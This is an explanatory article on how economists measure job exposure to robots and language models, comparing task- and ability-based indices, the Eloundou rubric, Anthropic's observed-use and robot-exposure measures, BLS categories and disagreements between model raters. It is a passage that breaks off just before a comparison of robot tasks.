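# How job exposure to robots and to language models is measured, and what each measure implies for work

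## What does it mean to say that a job is exposed to a technology?

A job is exposed to a technology when the technology could do some of the job's work or speed it up. Economists have been estimating exposure for US occupations for more than a decade. Early estimates covered computers in general, while most of the recent ones cover large language models (LLMs), which are artificial intelligence (AI) systems trained on text that can read and write language and code and often use software tools. In autumn 2026, the AI company Anthropic and a group from MIT and New York University each published estimates that also cover robots.

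The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) offers exposure scores to people choosing a career. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sorts 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high. BLS warns that a place in the top group does not predict job losses, lower pay or adoption of the technology by employers, though readers easily mistake the score for a forecast. A measure of exposure to robots also needs a definition of "robot". Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) defines one as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, so a surgical arm that a surgeon steers throughout does not count.

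### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists break jobs into tasks because machines seldom take over a whole occupation at once. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, gives the example of airport check-in. Machines now hand out boarding passes and assign seats, which gate agents used to do, and they also help agents rebook passengers quickly. A single rating for the whole job would hide the difference between the tasks machines have taken over and those they help agents do. Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output" and a skill as a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. A machine can therefore take over a task without changing the worker's skills. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, likewise divide the making of a shirt into design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales, each of which can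 be performed by people or by capital (machines and software).

The tasks usually come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It lists about 19,000 tasks, such as packing goods into boxes, across about 900 occupations. It also rates each occupation on 52 abilities, which are general human capacities such as manual dexterity or written expression. Each ability has a rating from 1 to 5 for its importance to the job and another from 0 to 7 for the level the job demands. O\*NET illustrates the level scale with examples. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) reproduces those for manual dexterity, which are screwing a light bulb into a socket (low), packing oranges in crates as quickly as possible (medium) and performing open-heart surgery (high).

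Labour-market analysts supplied the first O\*NET data, and surveys of workers and occupational experts have updated them since, but the task lists are still incomplete. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports on TaskNet, a Stanford project whose researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database.

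### From tasks to a score for the job

Take an invented job: a stockroom clerk at a firm that sells machine parts. The clerk has five tasks. In the table, 1 means that the technology can do the task and 0 that it cannot. (Real measures often allow part scores too.)

| Task | Share of working time | Robots | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and pack ordered parts | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Serve customers at the counter | 20% | 0 | 0 |
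| Answer customers' emails | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Update the stock records | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Repair damaged shelving | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure if every task counts equally | | 20% | 40% |
| Exposure if tasks count by time | | 50% | 20% |

The two rows describe the same job and the same machines but weight the tasks differently. If every task counts equally, robots can do one in five of the clerk's tasks and language models two in five, so the clerk looks more exposed to language models. Weighting tasks by time makes the clerk look more exposed to robots, because packing takes up half the week, while emails and records together take up a fifth.

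Tasks can also be weighted by importance. The International Labour Organization's brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) describes how researchers use O\*NET's importance ratings to average task scores. If the clerk's tasks rate 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 in the table's order, the ratings add up to 16. The job's exposure to robots, which comes from packing, is then 4/16, or 25%. Its exposure to language models, which comes from the two desk tasks, is 6/16, or about 38%.

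The choice of weighting may matter much less across a whole list of occupations than it does for one clerk. Massenkoff and McCrory weighted tasks by estimated time in Anthropic's measure of how people use its language model, Claude, at work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports that Massenkoff and McCrory found the weighting made little difference to their estimates. This is reassuring for language models, but it may not apply to robots in jobs like the clerk's, where one physical task takes up so much of the day.

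Omitting a task from the list can change a score too. Suppose the clerk also spends a fifth of the week training newcomers, but the list leaves this out. Packing takes half of the remaining time, or 40% of the week, so the clerk's true exposure to robots is 40% rather than the 50% calculated from the list.

A harder problem is that an average treats the tasks as independent. If the clerk has to stand at the counter all day anyway and packs between customers, a packing robot saves the firm very little, but the score is still 50%. BLS acknowledges this limitation in all five of the measures it combines.

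### Why 47% of jobs became 9%

The most famous number in this field is Frey and Osborne's estimate of how many US jobs computer-controlled equipment could take over, which they made by scoring whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 only if they judged every task automatable and a 0 otherwise. They then fitted a classifier, a statistical program that sorts new cases by their similarity to labelled ones. Its inputs were nine O\*NET variables representing things that machines did badly at the time, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation, and the occupations at high risk accounted for about 47% of US employment.

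Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) replied in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* with an average of 9% across 21 mostly rich countries, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. The two studies cover different workforces, but most of the fivefold gap between their figures comes from their different units of measurement.

Frey and Osborne applied their strict rule, that every task must be automatable, only to the 70 occupations they labelled. They estimated the probability for the other 632 from nine general ratings, without checking the task lists for work that was hard to automate. Everyone with the same job title also received the same probability. Arntz and colleagues allowed for differences in what people in the same occupation do, and argued that occupations labelled high-risk often contain a substantial share of work that is hard to automate. For example, if the classifier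 puts an occupation with 1,000 stockroom clerks at high risk, all 1,000 are counted as high-risk. If the clerks were asked what they do all week, perhaps 900 would say they spend part of it serving customers or mending shelving, and only the other 100 would do nothing but pack.

Both percentages are shares of jobs that pass a threshold, whereas a task-based exposure score measures a share of the work. The clerk in the table adds half a job's worth of work to robot exposure but nothing to a count of fully automatable jobs. Comparing 47% with a recent exposure figure is therefore a mistake. Machines have also improved since 2013, when the experts assumed that machines would remain unable to do most creative, social and non-routine cognitive work. According to the ILO brief, they underestimated what generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) could do.

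### Comparing scores on different scales

Some exposure scores are not percentages of anything. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, start from abilities instead of tasks. Each of the 52 abilities gets a number for how closely it relates to the things robots do, and an occupation's score is the weighted average of those numbers:

score = sum of (relatedness × weight) ÷ sum of weights, where weight = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

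An ability with importance 4 and level 3.5 has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. An ability with importance 2 and level 1.4 has a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so it counts for a fifth as much.

The resulting average has no natural unit, so Sartor and colleagues standardise it by subtracting the mean of all occupations from each occupation's score and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A score of zero marks an average occupation, which may still be quite exposed. Scores for their 774 occupations run from −2.38, for college teachers of foreign languages and literature, to 2.11, for pile-driver operators. Pile-driver operators are therefore about two standard deviations above the average, but their score doesn't measure how many of their hours a robot could work.

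A standardised score of 2.11 and a time share of 50% are on different scales, but researchers can compare how two measures rank the same occupations. BLS does this by converting each score into a percentile rank, the proportion of occupations that score strictly lower. Researchers use a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely two rankings agree. For five jobs with no ties, they take the difference between each job's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. They then multiply the sum by 6, divide by 120 (5 × (5² − 1)) and subtract the result from 1. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0.9 if two neighbouring jobs swap places (the squares add up to 2) and −1 if the whole order is reversed (the squares add up to 40).

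In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to judge whether current technology could feasibly take on a non-trivial share of the labour in each of 18,797 O\*NET tasks, separately for each of 124 economies. They then compared each country's ranking of occupations by exposure with the American ranking. The median correlation was 0.95 among high-income countries and 0.76 among low-income countries. However, a rank correlation ignores levels of exposure. They estimated that 3.3% of tasks were exposed in South Sudan and 61.6% in China, and two countries that far apart could in principle still have the same ranking.

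### From exposure to a changed job

A firm may use people for work that a machine could do because people are cheaper. When Autor wrote, Nissan relied heavily on industrial robots in its car plants in Japan and used far fewer in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. The robots could presumably have done the same work in both places.

Garg and colleagues build such local conditions into their scores, but most measures leave out cost, which makes a large difference for robots. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks make up 34% of all working hours. But robots are cost-competitive, meaning they cost no more than employing a person, in just 0.3% of job tasks.

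Even when a machine would pay for itself, employers may not buy it and workers may not use it. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers and found that exposure scores explain "some, but far from all" of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks. In most of the occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do. An occupation's score cannot capture these differences between people who do nearly the same work.

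Automation means that a machine takes over a task, while augmentation means that a person still does the task with the machine's help. Automation displaces workers if the firm then needs fewer people, but the firm may instead move them to other tasks, as when the clerk stops packing and spends longer at the counter. Neither BLS nor Sartor and colleagues separate these outcomes in their scores, so two occupations with the same exposure can have very different prospects.

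Acemoglu and Restrepo explain why automation can either lower or raise the demand for labour. The displacement effect takes tasks away from workers, while the productivity effect makes production cheaper and so raises the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. Demand is most likely to fall where wages were already low and the machine is only slightly better than the workers, because the firm then sheds labour and gains little. A robot that packs parts for slightly less than the clerk's wage removes half of the clerk's work and barely changes the price of the parts. A far cheaper robot might let the firm cut prices, sell more and hire more counter staff. New tasks also add to the demand for labour, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks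 changed.

Pay depends on which tasks are automated, as well as how many. Autor and Thompson, cited by Steele and Cruz, found that automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more workers and lowers its wages, while automating its inexpert tasks does the reverse. If the clerk needs little expertise to pack orders but a lot to know the parts, a packing robot should lead to fewer clerks with higher pay. Software that showed anyone at the counter which part to sell should lead to more clerks with lower pay.

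## How is exposure to language models measured?

Researchers measure a job's exposure to language models in four main ways. They look at how much time a model would save on each task, how closely AI relates to the abilities the job needs, what people already use a model for, or whether workers would accept what a model produces. The first method has influenced much of the other work because later studies have reused its scoring rules and often its scores, which date from 2023.

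### Time saved on each task

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scoring guide that most later studies have borrowed. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The guide counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built around one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it at equal quality. Quality is equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's then-best model, which could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless someone supplied it.

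| Label | When a task gets it | Example from the rubric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | No halving of the time at equal quality | Repairing products that fail inspection | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone could halve the time | Applying computing theory to new technology | 1 |
| E2 | Extra software built on the model could halve the time | Negotiating purchases or contracts | 0.5 |
| E3 | The model would also need to handle images | Reading text from PDFs | 0.5 |

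Eloundou and colleagues treat E3 as part of E2 in their calculations, so their main score for an occupation is:

exposure = share of tasks labelled E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks labelled E2

The half weight on E2 allows for the investment the extra software would require. The paper also reports a lower bound that counts only E1 and an upper bound that counts E2 in full.

The rubric's worked examples include an allergist's task of prescribing medication such as antihistamines. A model can suggest diagnoses and draft the prescription and case notes, so the task is not E0. It gets E2 rather than E1 because a doctor still has to make the final decision. It scores 0 on the lower bound, 0.5 on the main formula and 1 on the upper bound. Raters could reasonably disagree about such cases. For example, "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" got E1, although someone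 presumably has to take responsibility for that decision too.

To score a whole occupation, Eloundou and colleagues usually give O\*NET's "core" tasks twice the weight of its "supplemental" ones. Suppose the stockroom clerk's emails are E1 and the stock records are E2, because the model would need access to the firm's database. The other three tasks are E0, and only mending the shelves is supplemental. The weights add up to 9. The clerk's exposure is 2/9 (22%) on the lower bound, 3/9 (33%) on the main formula and 4/9 (44%) on the upper bound.

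The authors and annotators experienced in reviewing OpenAI models' output rated the tasks, and an early version of GPT-4 rated them separately. The human raters put 15% of tasks in E1 and 47% in either E1 or E2, while GPT-4 put 14% and 56% there. Under the main formula, about 19% of US workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed, and scores tended to be higher in better-paid occupations. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, stonemasons and pile-driver operators. Pile-driver operators have the highest robot score in Sartor and colleagues' index.

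People and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task belonged in E1, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two raters who assigned E1 at random to 15% and 14% of tasks would agree about 75% of the time, because both would leave most tasks out. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for E1, compared with 0.59 for the main score. Eloundou and colleagues treat neither the human nor the GPT-4 ratings as the truth, and acknowledge that their annotators knew little about many of the occupations they were rating.

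The original ratings are now badly out of date because models have advanced since 2023. The rubric puts summarising documents of more than 2,000 words and looking up recent facts online in E2, because both needed extra software at the time. Ordinary chatbots now do both. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, report that the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every three months since 2024, or about sixteenfold per year. In 2026, economists were still using the 2023 scores to study employment.

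### Links between AI and abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans built their index, AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), from abilities instead of tasks. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, and recruited people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. According to BLS, these respondents said whether each application was related to the abilities that people need at work. The link between an application and an ability is stronger when more respondents said the two were related, and an ability's score combines its links to all ten applications. An occupation's score is a weighted average of its ability scores, much as in the robot index of Sartor and colleagues. The language-model version uses only the links to language modelling.

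Suppose that 80% of respondents link language modelling to written expression and 10% link it to manual dexterity. A job that gives written expression a weight of 0.4 and dexterity a weight of 0.1 would score (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5, or 0.66. With the weights the other way round it would score 0.24. (A real score would cover every ability.)

The respondents judged whether AI was related to an ability, which is a much looser question than whether it could do a particular task. An editor and a judge both need to read and write well, but a court might not let a model do the judge's work. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that AIOE and the Eloundou scores both largely capture how cognitive a job is. If so, a study that finds a change in "AI-exposed" jobs may have found a change in office work that has little to do with AI.

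Eloundou and colleagues found almost no association between AIOE and their own scores after controlling for pay and several other measures of automation. The two results are compatible because some of those other measures also capture routine and cognitive work, so they could account for most of the overlap between the two indices.

### What people use a model for

Massenkoff and McCrory took a third approach in *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026. Their measure, observed exposure, starts from records of what people and companies use Claude for. The records cover conversations in the Claude app and requests that other companies' software sends to the model. Steele and Cruz say they come from August and November 2025.

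A task has to pass two tests before it counts at all. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give the exact rule. The records must contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, which is about 0.0025% of the traffic, and the task's score from Eloundou and colleagues must be 0.5 or more. A task that passes both tests gets:

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share

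The automated share is the proportion of uses in which Claude does the task rather than helping a person do it. If Claude answers the clerk's emails by itself in 60% of cases and helps with a draft in the rest, the task scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the scores across the occupation's tasks, using time weights from Claude.

Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. The paper emphasizes the gap between what models could do and what people use them for. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure is 94% based on the 2023 ratings, while observed exposure is 33%.

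Part of that gap comes from how the two figures are calculated, not from unused potential. Observed exposure gives half weight to tasks that workers do alongside Claude, so it would reach only 50% if they used Claude that way for every task. It also excludes work that people do with ChatGPT, Copilot or a specialised legal or medical product. The theoretical figure depends on the averaging method. Frank and colleagues used published task scores, weighted every occupation in the group equally, and got 74% instead of 94%.

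Massenkoff and McCrory also mention obstacles to using a model where it could help, including legal limits, the need for particular software and the time it takes a person to check the results. For example, they found no sign of people using Claude to authorise drug refills, though they think the task's E1 label is right.

The second test ties a measure of use in 2025 to judgements from 2023. A task scores zero if raters decided in 2023 that a model could not speed it up, however often people now use Claude for it. This has had little effect so far, because such tasks make up only 3% of Claude's recorded use. It will matter more as people use models for more of the work that the 2023 raters ruled out.

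### Workers' verdicts on the output

A record of use doesn't show whether the work was good. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested quality by having models do samples of the work and asking experienced workers to judge the results.

GPT-4 first picked out the O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task, with all the information needed to complete it. Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in no more than 700 words. Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers to the same example, without knowing that AI had written them, on a scale from 1 (start again) to 9 (better than an average worker). A score of 7 meant that the answer was just good enough for a manager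 to accept without edits.

The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. About 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% reached the standard of an average worker, and 27% exceeded it. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. These averages include models from 2023, so they understate what newer models can do. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

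Models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, with a success rate of 69%, and worst in legal work, with 50%. Computer and mathematical jobs were near the bottom, at 56%. This surprising ranking arises because the test leaves out purely physical tasks. A model may write a good maintenance report without being able to repair anything, and writing reports may be a small part of a mechanic's week. Converting a success rate into an exposure score therefore also requires knowing how much of the job the tested tasks make up. If models succeeded at 70% of the clerk's emails and record-keeping, which take up a fifth of the clerk's time, they could do about 14% of the job.

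This is the most direct evidence of the four, but the test differs from real work. Each model received everything it needed in one message, which makes the test easier than the job, where a worker may have to find the right file or ask colleagues. The test may be too hard in other ways, because the models could not open files, use software or ask questions.

### How BLS combines the measures

In August 2026 BLS combined five sources to produce its four exposure categories. Three are theoretical: AIOE, the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and scores by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the Eloundou rubric. The other two, Anthropic's observed exposure and a Microsoft measure, come from records of use. The Microsoft measure matches conversations with the Copilot assistant to work activities, and accounts for how often the model succeeded and how much of the activity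 it covered.

BLS converts each source's scores into percentile ranks and then takes two medians, one for the theoretical sources and one for the records of use. For example, an occupation with ranks of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.85 from the theoretical sources and 0.60 and 0.70 from the records of use has medians of 0.80 and 0.65. A clustering algorithm then sorts occupations into the four categories by grouping those whose pairs of medians are close together. Where a source didn't cover an occupation, BLS predicted the missing rank from the other sources and the occupation's broader group. It did this for 211 of the 4,155 ranks.

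Taking medians limits the effect of one outlying source, but the five sources are not fully independent. Anthropic uses the Eloundou scores to decide which tasks can count. Eisfeldt and colleagues use the Eloundou rubric, so two of the three theoretical sources share a definition of exposure. When those two agree closely, the median of the three will be at or near their shared rank, regardless of the AIOE rank. BLS also notes that all three assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, so combining them cannot bring the scores up to date.

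### What happens when a different model does the rating

Because rating about 19,000 tasks by hand is slow and expensive, researchers often have a language model do it. To test how much the choice of model matters, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three models rate the same tasks using the standard rubric (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, according to an index.vn summary of a Wall Street Journal report). The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. Differences this large can reverse the sign of an estimated effect on employment. LISER, a research institute in Luxembourg, describes a comparison of four models in which the share of occupations with "high exposure" ranged from 14% to 51%.

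These figures concern the level of exposure. Language models agree more on how jobs rank. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models rate 44 kinds of task in each of 25 groups of British occupations for *Nine Raters, One Index*, which they have since updated with newer models. They weighted the ratings by how important workers in a national survey said each task was to their own job. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another.

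The range can be this wide because many jobs may score just below a cut-off. Suppose one model scores four jobs at 0.35, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, and a second model scores each of them 0.06 higher. The order is identical and the scores are close, but no job passes 0.5 with the first model and two do with the second. Small differences in scores can therefore cause large changes in any reported number of "highly exposed" jobs.

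Henseke and colleagues also found that running the same model again hardly changed the ranking, but switching to another version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching to another company's model. A researcher who upgrades to the latest model could therefore easily mistake the effect of changing the rater for a change in AI itself.

Models have a similar problem when they judge finished work. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) had language models in 33 set-ups rate answers that workers had already rated for Mertens and colleagues. When a worker had scored two answers differently, the models put them in the same order as the worker more often than chance, but not reliably. The typical set-up matched the worker on 63% of these pairs and the best on 66%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simple statistical program that looked only at which words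 the answers contained matched 64%.

The models were much worse at matching the share of answers that workers found acceptable, which was 61%. Their own shares ranged from 3% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 98% (Llama-3.3-70B, which gave nearly everything the same score). One set-up's average score was within about a tenth of a point of the workers' average, but it still accepted 78% of the answers because its scores bunched together near the pass mark.

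The workers' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Only one worker rated each answer, so it is impossible to tell whether the worker or the model was mistaken. Lyu and Thompson split each occupation's ratings in half and found that the averages of the two halves agreed very little. The overall figure of about 60% is much more reliable than a figure for any one occupation would be.

### Proposed remedies

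One proposal is to have raters base their labels on evidence. A label alone does not show how the model that assigned it reached its decision, a weakness that *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) describes as "blackbox" scoring. To rate the task of taking customers' orders, for instance, a rater has to separate the steps a language model can do, such as adding up prices, from those it cannot.

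Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, built a system that searches news reports and research abstracts for evidence on each task. A language model then rates the task using this evidence and facts about the workplace, and must explain its reasoning. They also rewrote the rubric for AI systems of 2026, which can browse the web and use office software. Increasing the randomness of a model's output changed more than 20% of the labels when it rated tasks without evidence, but fewer than 1.6% when it had evidence. Where the two methods disagreed, both human and model judges preferred the evidence-based label in more than 72% of cases.

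Stable labels can still be wrong, and news reports may repeat companies' promotional claims. The scores with evidence also matched Claude's recorded use slightly more closely, but this is a weak test of what AI can do because people may not yet use it for everything it does well. In their later paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues found that the added material mainly shifted the level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking.

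The later paper also points out that evidence cannot settle how much weight to give a task that needs software nobody has built yet. With the usual half weight, one version of its index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do. With zero weight, the same version counts more. The choice of weight also explains why the stockroom clerk's exposure went from 22% to 44%. Since the weight is a choice about what "exposed" should mean, it is sensible to publish results for several weights.

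Another remedy is calibration, or adjusting a model's scores to match a sample of human ratings. Lyu and Thompson found that it almost eliminated the error in the average, but the adjusted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Always predicting the workers' overall acceptance rate gave an equally accurate total without a model. Calibration can therefore correct a national figure without showing much about which answers, or which jobs, differ from the average. Lyu and Thompson also reduced the average error in the acceptance rate from 10.5 to 5.8 percentage points by choosing the judge set-ups that best matched the workers' rate, instead of those that best ranked the answers.

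Henseke and colleagues accept that models will disagree and try to show how much this matters. They use each job's rank instead of its raw score, repeat every analysis with all nine models, and include the disagreement in their margins of error. Averaging the nine makes the ranking more reliable, though it cannot remove mistakes they all share. LISER likewise advises researchers to give policymakers a range instead of a single number.

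Exposure scores are hard to update because re-running the old rubric with a new model gives systematically different results, as Yin and her co-authors warn in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* Suppose GPT-4 rated 35% of the work in an occupation as exposed in 2023 and a new model rates 50% as exposed. AI may have improved, or the new model may have a lower threshold for rating work as exposed. One way to find out would be to have the new model apply both the 2023 rubric and an updated one. Since the same model would produce both scores, the difference between them would come from the change in the AI that the rubrics describe.

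## How much physical work can today's robots do, task by task?

Anthropic's estimate that robots can do three-quarters of physical work in the United States comes from its robot exposure index. To build the index, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff took the same O\*NET tasks used in the language-model studies and had Claude rate the physical ones. Their ratings describe the kind of place in which a robot can do a task, whereas the labels of Eloundou and colleagues describe how much time a language model would save. Sartor and colleagues note that the robot ratings depend on what robots have already demonstrated.

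### What counts as a robot

Anthropic defines a robot broadly, as a machine that senses and acts without someone steering it. The machine need not look like a person or move around, so automatic car washes and warehouse arms qualify, according to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

Some robots work on their own only part of the time. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that people had to control them remotely in many unusual situations. This example comes from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of 14 tasks for the research group Epoch AI.

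Rivière and Denain use a narrower definition that excludes machines that follow a script, such as an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. These machines make up the large majority of industrial robots in use. An automatic car wash could well meet Anthropic's definition but not theirs, because it goes through much the same routine for every car. Two studies can therefore differ on how much work robots can do while agreeing on what any particular machine can do.

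### The four levels

The robot index gives each physical task one of four levels. E1 is the weakest form of exposure in this index, whereas in the Eloundou labels it marks the tasks most exposed to language models.

| Level | Where robots can do the task | Illustration | Share of all working time | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere yet | Dressing a patient's wound | 12% | 26% |
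| E1 | Only in a setting built for robots | Fitting parts on an assembly line | 23% | 50% |
| E2 | In an orderly human workplace | Packing goods in a warehouse | 10% | 22% |
| E3 | In an unstructured setting | Driving a taxi through a city | 1% | 2% |

The same movements can belong at different levels depending on the setting. If a robot can pack the stockroom clerk's parts only when they arrive in identical trays, facing the same way, at a station with no people nearby, the task is E1. If it can also take parts from ordinary shelves in a tidy stockroom, the task is E2. For the task to be E3, the robot would also have to work somewhere like a building site, where the parts might be under a tarpaulin or in the back of a van.

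A short description such as "packing goods into boxes" doesn't specify any of this, so the rater has to judge how well robots can do that kind of work in general. The Korean news report *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) gives an assembly line as an example of a setting built for robots, a warehouse as an orderly workplace and a road as an unpredictable one.

### How the totals add up

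Physical tasks take up 46% of all working time in the United States. To get this figure, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff weighted each task by the time it takes and by the number of people in the occupation, so a task that fills half the week counts ten times as much in a job with a million workers as in a job with 100,000.

Adding the three levels at which robots can do the work gives:

23% + 10% + 1% = 34% of all working time

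34 ÷ 46 = 74% of physical working time

Without E1, the first headline figure falls to 11% and the second to 24%. Robots can do about three-quarters of physical work if employers rebuild their workplaces, about a quarter in ordinary human surroundings, and about 2% if those surroundings are also disorderly.

The lower figures slightly understate what robots can do today, because some employers have already rebuilt their workplaces to suit them. A car factory with a line designed for machines can use a robot for E1 work right away. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre, near Toronto, with robots. According to Rivière and Denain, that site handles nearly half of the company's online orders in the country. A hospital ward or a customer's kitchen is much harder to redesign, and a building site changes from day to day.

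The totals also depend on where the rater draws the line between levels. AI raters using the same rubric have produced very different totals for exposure to language models, and the robot totals could vary similarly. If a stricter rater moved a third of E1 work down to E0, the 74% would fall to 57%. If a more generous rater moved a third of E1 work up to E2, the share that robots can do in ordinary workplaces would rise from 24% to 41%, but this change would be easy to miss because the 74% would stay the same.

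### From tasks to occupations

An occupation's score is the average level of its tasks, weighted by working time. It runs from 0, if robots can do none of the work anywhere, to 3, if they can do all of it even in unstructured settings. The stockroom clerk spends half the week packing. If packing is E2 and the rest of the week counts as 0, the clerk scores 0.5 × 2, or 1. If robots could pack only at a purpose-built station, the clerk would score 0.5. The percentage of time exposed is 50% in both cases, but the score also reflects the settings in which robots can do the work.

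The average also loses information. A job made up entirely of E1 tasks scores 1, as does a job with a third of its time at E3 and the rest at E0. An employer could hand all of the first job to robots after rebuilding the workplace. In the second job, robots could do a third of the work without any rebuilding, but nothing would enable them to do the rest. The scale also treats the step from E1 to E2 as equal to the step from E2 to E3, although nobody has shown that the two steps are equally hard for robots or equally important to employers.

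Across the whole economy, the average level of an hour of physical work is (0 × 12 + 1 × 23 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 1) ÷ 46, which is 1. A robot can therefore do the typical hour of physical work only in a setting built for robots.

Taxi drivers and warehouse packers are among the most exposed workers. Choi reports that robots can do 97% of the work in packing jobs. Packers handle many different objects, but they do much the same thing with each one, on a flat floor in a building their employer controls.

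Drivers have no such control over their surroundings, which makes their high exposure more surprising. Rivière and Denain explain it by the kind of precision that the work needs. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room and still arrive, but it can't be 10 centimetres off when it picks up a glass. A robot that only has to get from one place to another also has no contact forces to manage, and engineers can train it in simulation with more confidence that its skills will carry over to the real world. An untidy setting is thus a much smaller obstacle for a machine that moves through it than for one that has to handle what is there. (A car that is 10 centimetres off course may still hit something, of course, so the point is about how often small errors matter.)

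Nurses and general repairers have low exposure. Anthropic found that robots can do little of their work even in highly controlled environments, so redesigning the workplace would not help much. Nurses deal with patients directly and need delicate hand skills. Aethon's T3, a hospital robot, finds its way around several floors by itself at less than 3 kilometres an hour. It might save a nurse some walking, but it can't do most of a nurse's work.

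Repair work combines several things that robots do badly. Rivière and Denain found that no robot had attempted the whole job of connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and the view is poor. In an easier test, a robot plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag. The closest any robot had come to assembling flat-pack furniture was a Berkeley machine that held planks in position while a person drove all the screws. The final plank had special handles so the robot could grip it. A general repairer also meets a different fault each time, often in a building that nobody would redesign for one repair.

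### What a demonstration proves

The ratings depend on what robots have demonstrated, but a demonstration is limited evidence of how well a robot would do a job. A video of a robot packing a box proves that it can do so at least once, with those objects and in that room. An employer also needs to know how often the robot succeeds, how fast it works, and whether it could handle other objects elsewhere.

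Short demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a company shows a robot packing 20 boxes in a row without a mistake. A robot that fails on one box in seven would still do this in about one of every 20 attempts, so a company that filmed enough attempts could get a perfect video of an unreliable robot. To be fairly sure that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, someone would have to watch it succeed about 300 times in a row.

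The best evidence of this kind comes from long runs. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, and 99.4% came out right. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. These results are good evidence for napkins and towels, which are flat and uniform, but a family's laundry also includes inside-out T-shirts, which a robot takes about 20 times as long as a person to fold.

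Rivière and Denain compared such evidence across their 14 tasks in February 2026. Five of them show how widely the results vary:

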